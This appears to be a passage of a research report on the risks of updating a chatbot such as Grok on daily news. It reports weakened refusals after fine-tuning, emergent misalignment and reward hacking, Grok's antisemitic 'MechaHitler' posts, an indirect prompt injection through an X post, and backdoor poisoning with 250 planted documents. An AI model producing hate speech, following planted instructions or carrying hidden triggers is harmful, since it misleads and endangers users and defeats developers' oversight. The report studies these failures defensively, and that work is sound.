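Training a chatbot on harmless text can make it more willing to help with harmful requests. In one early test, a single training pass through an ordinary set of instructions and answers raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of seriously harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8%. Other models barely changed after similar training. Most of these experiments used instructions, maths problems or code, so they show that a news update could weaken refusals, but not how likely that is.

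### Ordinary instructions, more harmful answers

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained two finished assistants, each on Alpaca or Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. Before and after this training, they gave each assistant 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories that OpenAI or Meta prohibits. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. The system prompt was the same both times, so it can't explain the change in ratings. The table gives the share of answers rated 5.

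| Assistant | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The first row corresponds to about 105 seriously harmful answers instead of 18. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened refusals more, but extra passes through the data didn't reliably do so. In every case the researchers show, some categories were affected more than others, including malware, fraud and political campaigning. Political campaigning is relevant to a chatbot that has just been trained on election news.

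Later tests found similar losses in other models, though all were small and released in 2024 or earlier. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B complied with more harmful requests after training on school maths, sentiment labels or code. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial losses in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B after training LoRA adapters on the same maths problems.

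The size of the loss varies a lot, however. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), training Llama 2 7B to summarise conversations raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%. The same training raised Gemma 1.1 7B's rate only from 1.8% to 2.0%. Training on maths problems had little effect on either model. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) suggests that weakened alignment is "a structural property of fine-tuning itself", which seems too strong given the Gemma results. A developer would have to measure the effect on its own model.

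### The first few words of an answer

Practice at summarising may make a model less likely to refuse because, as Qi, Panda and colleagues argue, refusal training mainly changes the first few words of an answer. In their tests, the Llama 2 assistant began its answers to 96.1% of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which had no refusal training, gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time. When the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. In ordinary text, an apology like that is rarely followed by what someone asked for, so a model that predicts the next word is likely to continue with a refusal.

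They also measured the KL divergence between the assistants' word probabilities and the base models' while both processed harmful answers. It was much larger over the first few tokens than over later ones. This is to be expected from how developers train refusals. People who write example answers don't start with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal rarely gets far enough into a harmful answer to receive a penalty for it.

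A small change to the opening can then have a large effect. Suppose an assistant opens with a refusal 98% of the time, and gives a harmful answer 70% of the time when it doesn't. It gives harmful answers in 0.02 × 0.7 = 1.4% of all cases. If training on something else lowers the chance of an opening refusal to 75%, that rises to 0.25 × 0.7 = 17.5%, even though the chance of a harmful answer after any other opening is still 70%.

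The paper's most detailed evidence that later training changes the opening words more than the rest comes from training on deliberately harmful examples. For harmless text, the better evidence is that keeping the opening words nearly fixed during training prevented most of the loss of refusals in Llama 2.

Refusal training doesn't have to be this shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) presents the training examples in stages and reports that this suppressed unsafe words about three times as strongly overall as standard DPO, and 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens. If SpaceXSI trains Grok's refusals in a similar way, results from Llama 2 may overstate the risk.

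### Recognising harm without refusing

A model may still recognise a request as harmful after harmless training has made it more willing to answer. *DataShield* (2026) reports that harmless training left models' perception of harm intact but made them more compliant overall. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signal of harm gets clearer as a harmful answer continues, although the signal appears mainly when researchers insert the marker that opens an assistant's turn.

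This fits a second explanation, in which refusal depends on particular directions in the model's internal activity. As with the overlapping keys in model editing, training on another subject can shift activity along those directions by accident. For example, a model might refuse when a request scores above 1 on some internal scale. If every training example rewards a direct answer, training might lower all scores by 0.3. The model would still refuse a request that had scored 3, but it would now answer one that had scored 1.2. This could explain why refusals weaken more for some categories of request than for others.

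*RefusalGuard* supports this explanation. When its method protected the internal structure associated with refusals during training, models kept much more of their safety and still performed competitively on maths. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises a related idea, that an aligned model sits in a "safe basin", a region of weight settings in which it behaves safely. Further training can push the weights out of this region if the best weights for the new task lie elsewhere.

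The two explanations are compatible, since a weaker internal push towards refusal would show up first as a lower probability of "I cannot".

### From instructions to news

Training on news articles probably weakens refusals less than training on Alpaca, whose examples all show an assistant doing what a user asked. An article contains no request, so it gives the model no direct practice in complying.

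But documents can change an assistant's behaviour without containing any examples of it, as Thinking Machines Lab found when company documents made Qwen3-8B much worse at following instructions. If that kind of training moves an assistant back towards its base model, refusals are likely to suffer too, because base models answer most harmful requests. (An assistant that follows instructions badly might also be less useful to someone with a harmful request, which would partly offset this.)

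The methods that teach facts best may carry more risk than training on plain articles. Self-distillation and several of the synthetic-text methods use questions with direct answers, so their training data more closely resembles Alpaca. This is only an inference, but a developer could test it cheaply by training two copies of an assistant on the same news, one on articles and one on questions and answers, and comparing their responses to the same harmful requests.

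The closest evidence on factual updates comes from Suresh and Hariharan's editing test, in which Llama 3 8B's refusal score fell. The edits also damaged the model's general knowledge, so the lower score may reflect overall damage to the model more than a specific loss of refusals.

The risk mainly concerns the cheaper updates that train a finished assistant, because a developer who repeats post-training does the refusal training last.

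### Emergent misalignment

Weakened refusals make a model too compliant. Emergent misalignment is a different failure, in which a model trained on a narrow, flawed task gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues named it in 2025, after they trained GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code without mentioning the flaws. The model then sometimes gave dangerous advice or expressed hostility to humans in conversations that weren't about code. In a control, the requests explained that the insecure code was for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. Training on these examples had no such effect, so insecure code alone doesn't seem to be the cause.

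OpenAI researchers tested whether the failure depends on damage to safety training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse. It initially scored 7% on their misalignment measure because of a few narrow problems, but it was not broadly misaligned. After training on incorrect answers, it became about as broadly misaligned as the version with safety training. So a developer can't assume that protecting refusals also prevents this failure.

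One explanation, reflected in the paper's title, is that the flawed examples strengthen a "persona", a character that would give such answers and also behave badly elsewhere. Other work suggests that the model's starting state matters. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity on each test question before the narrow training to partly predict how well-behaved its answer would be afterwards. They also varied the learning schedule and found no strong case of a model that learned the narrow task equally well but stayed better behaved.

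These experiments are indirect evidence about daily updates. They used narrow, flawed tasks, while an ordinary day's news covers many subjects. An article about a fraud also describes it as a fraud, which makes it more like the security-class control than the unexplained insecure code. A batch of confident but wrong answers, written automatically from mistaken reports, would be somewhat closer to the tasks in the experiments, though a wrong vote count is still very different from dangerous advice.

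Training on documents can also prevent the failure. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found emergent misalignment in models that had learned reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating. Standard alignment training made the models safe in chat, but they still misbehaved in agentic tasks. The researchers eliminated the effect with pretraining-style documents that broke the association between reward hacking and bad behaviour.

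### When the news is about the chatbot

A chatbot trained on the news would learn what journalists write about chatbots, including itself. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) is the first controlled study of how such text affects a model's behavior. The researchers trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, changing only the text about AI. One model's training data kept the natural amount of this text, and another's had most of it removed. The other two models got extra synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AIs behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model and well for the other. These documents included mock news articles, research papers and science fiction.

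In each test question, a base model had to choose what an AI assistant would do in a given scenario, with one aligned and one misaligned option. For example, an AI designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned option. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in the first set of questions but not those in the second.

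| Text about AI | Scenarios in the documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Natural amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

The documents about good behaviour had a much larger effect than those about bad behaviour. The model with extra documents about bad behaviour scored close to the 50% expected from random guessing, so it hadn't clearly learned to prefer misaligned options. It also did no worse than the ordinary model on the second set.

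All four models then went through the same post-training. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the ordinary model chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, while the model with good documents chose it 9% of the time. Oddly, the model with bad documents also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target.

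That reassurance may not apply to updates, which come late. In base models, documents added near the end of training raised or lowered misalignment more than similar documents spread throughout, and some of the late additions about bad behaviour left misalignment higher even after post-training. The version most like an update added a billion tokens of continued pretraining, half synthetic documents about good behaviour and half replayed training data. After post-training, that model chose the misaligned option 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had the documents from the start.

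If 1% of the news were about AIs behaving badly, a chatbot trained on 3.5 billion tokens of news a day, as estimated earlier, would see 35 million tokens on that subject daily and pass this experiment's 500 million in about two weeks. Those tokens would be a much smaller share of its training text, though, and Grok is far larger than the models in the experiment, so the effect could be quite different.

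This question is particularly relevant to Grok because news outlets widely covered its antisemitic posts of July 2025. With search, xAI could tell Grok not to look itself up. A developer who trains a chatbot on news would have to filter or rewrite the articles about it beforehand, and removing them would also leave the chatbot ignorant of news about itself. In the experiment, adding good examples worked better than removing AI text and required no filtering.

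Training on the good documents lowered average scores on seven benchmarks from 49% to between 45% and 47%, and the continued-pretraining version dropped from 53% to 47% on MMLU. Tice and colleagues ran each condition only once, so some of this may be chance. They also measured which of two options a model said it would choose, and those results don't establish how it would act as an agent or whether it would refuse a harmful request. The documents didn't protect models against emergent misalignment.

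### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to add examples of harmful requests being refused to the training data. When Qi and colleagues did this while training GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, 500 such examples lowered the rate of seriously harmful answers from 31.8% to 19.7%. The original model's rate was 5.5%, so the examples prevented less than half of the increase. Using 1,000 examples did no better, at 22.1%.

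A test on Llama 3.1 8B was even less favourable. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) trained the model to sort news articles by topic. The training mixture apparently also contained harmful examples, making this a harder test than ordinary news would be. After the researchers added 500 safe examples, the model sorted 90.8% of articles correctly but scored 84.5 for unsafe answers on one safety test. Their own method, which constrains the tokens that matter most for safety, lowered that score to 1.0 and accuracy to 87.8%.

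Qi, Panda and colleagues limit change in the first five tokens of an answer. Their method multiplies each token's usual training step by

$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\big(\beta_t\,[\log \pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t)]\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ is the original assistant, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, both given the text so far, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A larger $\beta_t$ means a tighter limit. The researchers set it to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 after that. Suppose training has raised a word's probability from 10% to 40%. If the word is third in the answer, the next step is only 12% of its usual size. If it is the twentieth, the step is 93%. These are the results for Llama 2 7B, whose rate of harmful answers was 1.5% before training:

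| Harmless task | Harmful answers, ordinary training | Harmful answers, limited training | Task score, ordinary | Task score, limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising conversations | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Writing database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| School maths | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

This is a good trade on the first two tasks, but on maths the model scored four points lower in exchange for avoiding a very small loss of safety. News is a harder case because the method resists changes to the opening words of an answer, and the answer to "Who won yesterday's election?" may begin with "Lee". A developer could get around this by writing the training answers as full sentences that put the name later. The method has nothing to protect when the training data is plain articles, since the first five words of an article aren't the start of an assistant's answer.

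The same researchers also tried making refusals deeper before any further training. They trained Llama 2 on 256 examples in which an answer starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal, mixed with the model's own answers to ordinary requests. This model lost less safety in later harmless training. Its win rate in a general comparison of answers fell from 51.8% to 49.5%, which is a small loss if this training is only needed once. Distillation from the original assistant is another option if the repair prompts include harmful requests.

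Freezing selected weights is harder to assess, because the available measurements come from a much simpler problem. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Provably Safe Model Updates* on a small network that had to learn new handwritten digits while keeping a guarantee about old ones. The network got 20% of the new task right without freezing, 39% with the most important 5% of weights frozen and 14% with half of all weights frozen. When the researchers used sample data from the new task to choose which weights to freeze, the best result was 73%, with 82.5% of weights frozen. The results varied widely between runs. A developer training a chatbot on news would have such sample data, since the day's articles are available before training begins.

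### Updates with a guarantee

With all of these methods, the developer has to test the updated model, and the test may miss a problem. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues instead try to prove beforehand that an update can't break a chosen requirement. Their method looks for a region of weight settings around the current model in which every setting meets the requirement. In the simplest version, each weight gets a lower and an upper limit. The developer can then train on any data, and software moves any weight that has left its range back to the nearest limit.

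In the three-weight election model from the start of this report, suppose we must guarantee Ortiz a probability of at least 80% for 2022. The shared weight and the 2022 weight both start at −1. If neither may rise above −0.7, their total can't exceed −1.4, which gives Ortiz 80.2% in the worst case. The weight for yesterday can move freely because it has no effect on 2022. The first training step on Lee's victory would raise the shared weight to −0.27, but the software caps it at −0.7. Lee's probability for yesterday then reaches 51% instead of 61%, while Ortiz's for 2022 is still 85%. Further steps can keep raising Lee's probability through the weight for yesterday, so the guarantee slows learning without preventing it.

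For a refusal requirement, the developer would also need enough test requests. If the researchers' bound for a limited sample applied to $N$ requests, the measured worst-case rate of harmful answers would have to stay below the permitted rate by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}$$

where $\beta$ is the accepted chance that the guarantee is wrong. With 330 requests and $\beta$ = 5%, the margin is 6.7 percentage points. To guarantee a rate of at most 10%, the worst model in the region could give harmful answers to no more than 3.3% of the test requests. With 10,000 requests, the margin shrinks to 1.2 points. The requests must also be a random sample of the ones the guarantee is meant to cover, which is difficult when users keep inventing new ones.

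Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues have shown useful guarantees only for systems much simpler than a chatbot. In the tests closest to language models, they classified hate speech and the sentiment of posts. A large, fixed model turned each text into a list of numbers, and the update changed only the single layer that assigned the label. Accuracy on the new data sometimes fell slightly, and the guaranteed minimum accuracy on the old data was often high enough to be useful.

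Calculating the limits for a whole chatbot would be much harder. The method estimates the worst case one layer at a time, and its estimates become more pessimistic with each layer. In a deep network, the early layers may have almost no room to change. ROME and MEMIT store facts in the early and middle layers, so a guarantee on refusals could rule out the changes an update needs.

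## False, planted and deleted text: reading it or training on it

A chatbot that searches can repeat a false post minutes after it appears, and a stranger can sometimes steer its answers with one message. But the post doesn't change the weights, so the developer can usually fix this by removing the post or the instruction that made the model follow it. Training on the same post causes damage more slowly, but the damage is much harder to reverse. Grok's failures in July 2025 came mostly from text in its context, and xAI stopped the worst of them within a day.

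### Sixteen hours in July 2025

Grok has an account on X that replies to users who mention it. On July 4, 2025, Musk announced that Grok had improved "significantly", according to Maginative. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI also changed Grok's published instructions that holiday weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, xAI updated software that runs upstream of the account. The next day, the account praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler".

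xAI apologised late that Friday, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. In the statement, which KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes at length, the company blamed old code that made Grok susceptible to X users' posts, including extremist ones. The update was active for 16 hours, so it must have ended at about 3 p.m. on July 8. xAI then removed the old code.

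The company's engineers also experimented with the prompt to find which lines were responsible. They identified three, which Willison reproduces: a description of Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", an instruction to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering, and an instruction to reply "just like a human" and be engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to reinforce a thread's existing leanings, including hate speech, when it should have refused.

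Grok can take on the tone of an extremist post without being trained on it. When a user writes such a post and mentions Grok, software puts the thread into the model's context with an instruction to match the thread's tone, and the model does so. Its reply then joins the thread, so the next request may start from a more extreme thread.

Outsiders can't confirm the diagnosis, because xAI's published prompts were incomplete. Willison first suspected the published line about political incorrectness instead. The prompt also probably wasn't the whole cause. xAI described the faulty update as independent of the language model, but Willison quotes Ian Bicking's objection that a small change to the system prompt doesn't push other companies' models into racism. Musk wrote on July 12 that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but that there was "too much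 garbage coming in at the foundation model level".

These accounts can be reconciled, because the context can only bring out behaviour that the weights make likely enough. The same three lines might have made a model with firmer refusals merely rude. Anyone with the original prompt could test this by giving the prompt and the same threads to several companies' models.

Two earlier incidents listed by the Future of Life Institute also began with the system prompt. In one, Grok briefly censored answers about Musk and Donald Trump spreading disinformation. The institute dates this incident to February 2024 but links to an article from February 2025. In the other, in May 2025, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed both incidents on unauthorised changes by an employee and quickly reversed the changes.

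### Grok 4 looks itself up

xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, the day after the antisemitic posts, and users soon found two more problems. Asked about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, the new model sometimes searched X for posts from Musk's account before it answered. And when users asked only for its surname, it consistently replied "Hitler", according to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*.

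xAI's explanation, which Willison quotes, involves search in both cases. Asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but that it was made by xAI, so it looked for what Musk or the company had said. It has no surname either, so it searched the web and found the viral jokes about MechaHitler. A failure of Grok 3 on Tuesday had become web pages by the weekend, and those pages shaped the answers of a different model.

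By July 15, xAI had changed the prompt again. The new version included the lines described earlier, about independent analysis and distrusting outside sources on Grok's identity, and an instruction to trust its "own knowledge and values". xAI later extended the ban on such searches to those a user explicitly requests.

### When "own knowledge" includes the posts

The new instruction made the model rely on its weights rather than on search results. This was sensible in July 2025, because Grok 4's documented cutoff was November 2024 and its weights contained nothing about MechaHitler.

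Grok 4.3 has a cutoff of December 2025. Unless xAI filtered the training data, the model was probably trained on months of news coverage, jokes and quoted posts about the incident. Following the same instruction would then make it rely on some of the material the instruction was written to keep out. The model can't solve this by ignoring outside sources, because everything it learned in pretraining came from them, and its weights don't record the source of each claim.

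The arithmetic of the toy election model shows the difference. Suppose a total of −5 in favour of the bad surname gives it a probability of 0.7%, and the jokes in the search results add 4. The total becomes −1 and the probability 27%. Telling the model not to search takes it back to 0.7%. Now suppose training on the coverage raises the total in the weights from −5 to −2. Without any search, the probability is 12%, and an instruction not to search can't lower it. (These numbers are invented. Nobody has published a measurement of this for Grok.)

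xAI could still add a sentence such as "You have no surname" to the prompt, which would compete with the weights instead of relying on them. The coverage might also do some good. Most journalists condemned the posts, and a model trained on their articles could learn to describe the incident accurately. The danger is greater with a stream of raw X posts, where the joke may outnumber the explanation.

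### What nobody knows about Tay

People often cite Microsoft's Tay to show what happens when a chatbot learns from the public. Microsoft put Tay on Twitter, as X was then called, on March 23, 2016, and took it offline about 16 hours later, after it had posted racist and pro-Hitler messages. Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, apologised and blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability, which he didn't describe.

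Tay posted some of its worst messages because users told it to repeat after them. A program can do that by copying from the conversation, without learning anything. Other messages looked spontaneous. Tay may have produced them by updating its weights during the day, by storing users' sentences and reusing them with other people, or by following the tone of each conversation, as Grok did nine years later. Microsoft doesn't appear to have published enough detail to determine which.

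Tay is therefore weak evidence about weight updates. It also predates the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 and which Grok and its competitors use. Tay does show that strangers will start attacking a public chatbot within hours. A developer who trained on the day's conversations would be training partly on those attacks.

### One post in the context

In February 2025, Fabian Stelzer posted a made-up word on X along with an instruction to Grok. Anybody who then used that word in a question to Grok 3 got a haiku praising an AI product called Glif. Grok had searched X for the word, found the post, and treated its text as a request. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Willison, who describes the example, called X "one of the most hostile environments I could imagine" for such attacks.

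The attack took little effort, worked immediately and affected every user who typed the word, but only while the post appeared in the search results. An operator can also block the account or train the model to treat retrieved text as information and never as an instruction. This training helps but doesn't work perfectly.

### 250 documents in the weights

Planting a similar trigger in the weights takes more text, though much less than researchers used to assume. Earlier work measured planted text as a share of the training data, and 0.1% of a large model's data would be an impractical amount for an attacker to plant. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attack's success depends on the number of planted documents and hardly at all on their share of the data. The study was a joint project of the UK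 AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data. These documents trained the models to produce gibberish when a certain phrase appeared in the prompt and to write normally otherwise.

A hundred documents weren't enough to do this reliably, but 250 were, at every model size. The researchers measured success by how much the phrase raised the perplexity of the model's output. The text was already visibly broken at an increase of 50, and all the models given at least 250 documents ended above 200. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training tokens, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest.

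Two further experiments are closer to a weight update. In the first, Souly and colleagues continued training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters, this time teaching it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of planted examples again mattered much more than their share of the training text. Training on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps slowly weakened the behaviour, at a rate that depended on how the planted text had been mixed in. This is mildly encouraging, since a model updated every day would keep receiving clean text, but an attacker could also keep posting planted text.

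In the second, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and the finished assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples for Llama from 1,000 to 100,000 had very little effect on the attack. Without the trigger, the Llama assistant still refused harmful requests and did about as well on standard benchmarks as one trained without the planted examples. A company that tested its update only on ordinary questions would therefore have released the compromised model.

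These results have limits. Gibberish is about the easiest behaviour to plant, and Anthropic notes that earlier studies found it harder to make a model write insecure code or ignore its safety training. Grok has more than 100 times as many weights as the largest model tested. The researchers didn't check whether behaviour planted in pretraining survives realistic post-training, and they call earlier findings on this inconclusive.

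Clean text can contradict a planted falsehood, but it can't contradict what a model learns about a planted trigger, because no other document uses the attacker's trigger phrase. This may be part of the reason clean text dilutes trigger attacks so little. Thousands of correct reports would contradict a false claim that Ortiz won the election, but perhaps only one would contradict a false claim about a county court ruling.

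The best methods for teaching facts could make this worse. EntiGraph would turn a single false article of 1,000 tokens into about 350,000 tokens of training material, compared with about 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. The rewriting would preserve an ordinary lie very well, though it would probably destroy a trigger based on gibberish, because the language model would summarise the gibberish or leave it out.

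Anthropic argues that an attacker's main difficulty has always been getting the right documents into the training data at all, rather than the number of documents. A company that trained every night on that day's X posts would remove much of this difficulty, since posting is free. Anthropic also argues that defenders have an advantage because the attacker has to act first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the trained model. That advantage shrinks if the company has only one night to inspect them.

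### The Pravda network and two very different results

The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in dozens of languages. The sites have few human readers. The American Sunlight Project, an organisation that studies disinformation, estimated in early 2025 that they published at least 3.6 million articles a year, and suggested that the articles might be intended for AI models.

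NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested this in March 2025. For each of 15 false claims that the network had spread, it gave ten chatbots, including Grok, a neutral prompt, a leading prompt and one that openly asked for disinformation. The chatbots repeated the claims in about 33% of their answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found a much lower rate in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* They questioned four chatbots, including Grok, and 5% of the answers repeated disinformation. About 8% referred to sites in the network, and many of those answers warned that the source was disputed.

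The choice of questions probably explains much of this gap. NewsGuard began with claims that the network was known to promote, and two thirds of its prompts pushed the chatbot towards accepting them. That is a reasonable way to find weaknesses, but it doesn't estimate how often an ordinary user would see Russian propaganda. Alyukov and colleagues attribute the references they found to data voids, subjects that reliable outlets have covered so little that a search returns mostly bad pages.

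Neither result shows that the network has changed any model's weights. In NewsGuard's test, several chatbots cited the network's articles directly, which suggests they found them by searching. A chatbot that repeats a claim newer than its training cutoff must also have got it from the context. A tester could look for an effect on the weights by turning search off, asking the same questions about claims older than the cutoff, and comparing the answers with those of a model trained before the network grew. Even then, the model might have learned the claims from the Russian state media that the network's sites copy.

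If search is the cause, a company can block the 150 sites and the answers should improve at once, though search could still find copies on other sites. If the claims are in the weights, blocking the sites only helps keep the claims out of the next training run.

### A post that lasts ninety minutes

Suppose a user posts on X at 9 p.m. on election night that officials have found 4,000 uncounted ballots and that Ortiz has won. At 10 p.m., the user replies with a correction saying the ballots were from 2022. At 10:30, the user deletes both posts. One company runs a chatbot with live search, and another collects posts at 9:45 to train its model overnight.

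| Time | Searching chatbot | Retrained chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 9:30 p.m. | May repeat the claim, with a link to the post | Has no information about the election |
| 10:15 p.m. | May find the correction in the same thread | Still has no information; the company has saved the post without its correction |
| 11 p.m. | Finds neither post, or finds copies by other people | Training begins |
| 8 a.m. | Can cite the official result | May repeat the claim, with no link |

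Search can still return the text of a deleted post, because an index can keep the post for a while, and screenshots and articles that quote it can stay online for years. The post also remains in the context of the conversation where a user got the wrong answer at 9:30. But a new conversation at 8 a.m. starts with whatever is online by then.

The retrained chatbot would probably have been trained on correct reports as well, and might well name Lee. If it names Ortiz, the user has no obvious way to find out why. If asked for its source, the model could easily produce a made-up link, because the weights don't store a claim together with a web address. The company, however, can search its own copy of the training text for "uncounted ballots". The Allen Institute for AI offers a tool of this kind for its open OLMo models, called OLMoTrace, which finds passages in the training data that match a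 model's answer word for word. A match doesn't prove that the passage caused the answer. If a language model has rewritten each post hundreds of times, the company also needs a record linking every rewritten version to its original.

That record also creates a privacy problem. To remove a deleted post's influence later, the company has to know what the post was, so it has to keep a copy of, or an identifier for, a post its author wanted gone.

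### Taking a claim back out

The company could train the model on the correction the next night. This may work, but as with model editing, a sentence saying that Ortiz didn't win could still strengthen the link between "Ortiz" and "won". A text that names the real winner and leaves Ortiz out is safer. Until the next training run, the company could put the correction in the system prompt, using the context to compensate for the error in the weights.

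Training on a correction also doesn't return the weights to where they would have been without the false text. The toy model from the start of this report originally gives Lee 27% for yesterday's election. One training step on the false post lowers that to 18%, and a step on a correct report after that raises it to 53%.

| Training history | Lee, yesterday (correct) |
|---|---|
| One correct report | 61% |
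| False post, then one correct report | 53% |
| The same, then subtract the change that the false post made | 66% |

The last row shows that even if the company had saved the exact change from the false post and subtracted it, the model would not match one that had never seen the post. The false post made the model more wrong, so the correct report caused a larger step than it otherwise would have. The leftover effect favours the right answer in this case, but in a model with a trillion weights nobody could predict which other answers it would affect.

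The only way to remove the post's influence completely is to go back to the weights saved before that night and repeat all the training since then without the post. By the earlier rough estimate, one day's training would cost about $4,400. If somebody deletes a post that is 90 days old, the company would have to repeat 90 days of training, for about $394,000, and then redo post-training and testing. People delete posts every day, so the company would have to process the deletions in batches. Training a new model from scratch every month, as Musk has said he plans to do, would remove the influence of deleted posts without extra training, provided the company takes them out of its data before each run.

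If the company stored each day's news in its own adapter, it could remove a post by retraining only that day's adapter without it. That works only while the adapters stay separate, and they interfere with each other when many are active at once.

Researchers have developed unlearning methods to avoid this retraining. These methods usually train the finished model to stop giving certain answers while keeping the rest of its behaviour. But a model can stop giving an answer without losing the information. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger took models that had supposedly unlearned a set of facts and trained them again on some of those facts. The models then recovered 88% of their original accuracy on the facts left out of this training.

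Compressing a model by rounding its weights can undo unlearning too. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reports that models treated with one group of unlearning methods kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, and 83% after rounding the weights to four bits. Unlearning methods try to change the weights very little to avoid damaging other abilities, and rounding erases many of those small changes, as it does with the changes In-Cell Learning makes.

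Incomplete unlearning may be good enough for a false election report, because the company only needs the model to stop repeating the report in normal use. It is much less adequate when a person has a right to have their data erased.

### Ireland's inquiry into Grok's training data

Whether X may use Europeans' public posts to train Grok has been in dispute since 2024. Ireland's Data Protection Commission handles such cases for the whole EU because X's European operations are in Ireland. According to The Record's *European data privacy watchdog closes case against X*, X used EU citizens' data to train Grok from May 7 to August 1, 2024. Engadget's *X won't train Grok on EU users' public posts* reported that the commission went to the Irish High Court, and that X suspended the practice and then gave it up permanently. The law firm Pinsent Masons adds that X deleted the data it had already processed.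 Deleting the data doesn't change a model already trained on it, so it remains unclear what happened to any such weights.

On April 11, 2025, the Data Protection Commission (2025) opened a formal inquiry into X's use of personal data in European users' public posts to train the Grok models. It is examining whether X had a lawful basis for this use, was open about it, and respected purpose limitation, the rule that a company may not collect data for one purpose and freely use it for another. The commission can fine a company up to 4% of its global revenue, according to Reuters' *Irish regulator investigates X over use of EU personal data* (2025).

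By the end of 2025, X had answered several rounds of questions in the inquiry, and the Data Protection Commission was still gathering information, according to its *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026). The commission doesn't appear to have announced a decision by early December 2026, 20 months after the inquiry opened. Before it can conclude a cross-border case like this one, it also has to consult the other European regulators concerned, who can object to its draft decision.

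Two more recent Irish cases are easy to confuse with this one. In February 2026, the Data Protection Commission (2026) opened a separate inquiry into sexualised images made with Grok. In November, X suspended training on data gathered by its AI agent, Grok Bot. UA.News' *Irish regulator halts X AI training on Grok Bot data*, relaying a report by Politico Europe, says the concern was about third parties, such as someone who appears in holiday photos that a friend shares with the agent. EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026) gives the same account. On December 4, the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) announced that several companies had promised not to train on private communications, but did not name them.

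In the United States, by contrast, X still trains Grok on users' posts by default, according to Tech Times' *X Petitions FTC to End Twitter Privacy Order* (2026).

European data protection law applies to searching as well as training, because fetching and summarising a post also processes personal data. But if a regulator objected to the searching, the company could exclude European accounts from its search tool and comply from the next answer onward. The equivalent order for a trained model might require a new model. In an American precedent from 2021, the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app, delete the face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures. If a chatbot were updated every night on X posts, a similar order could force the company to return to the last version trained before the disputed posts came in.

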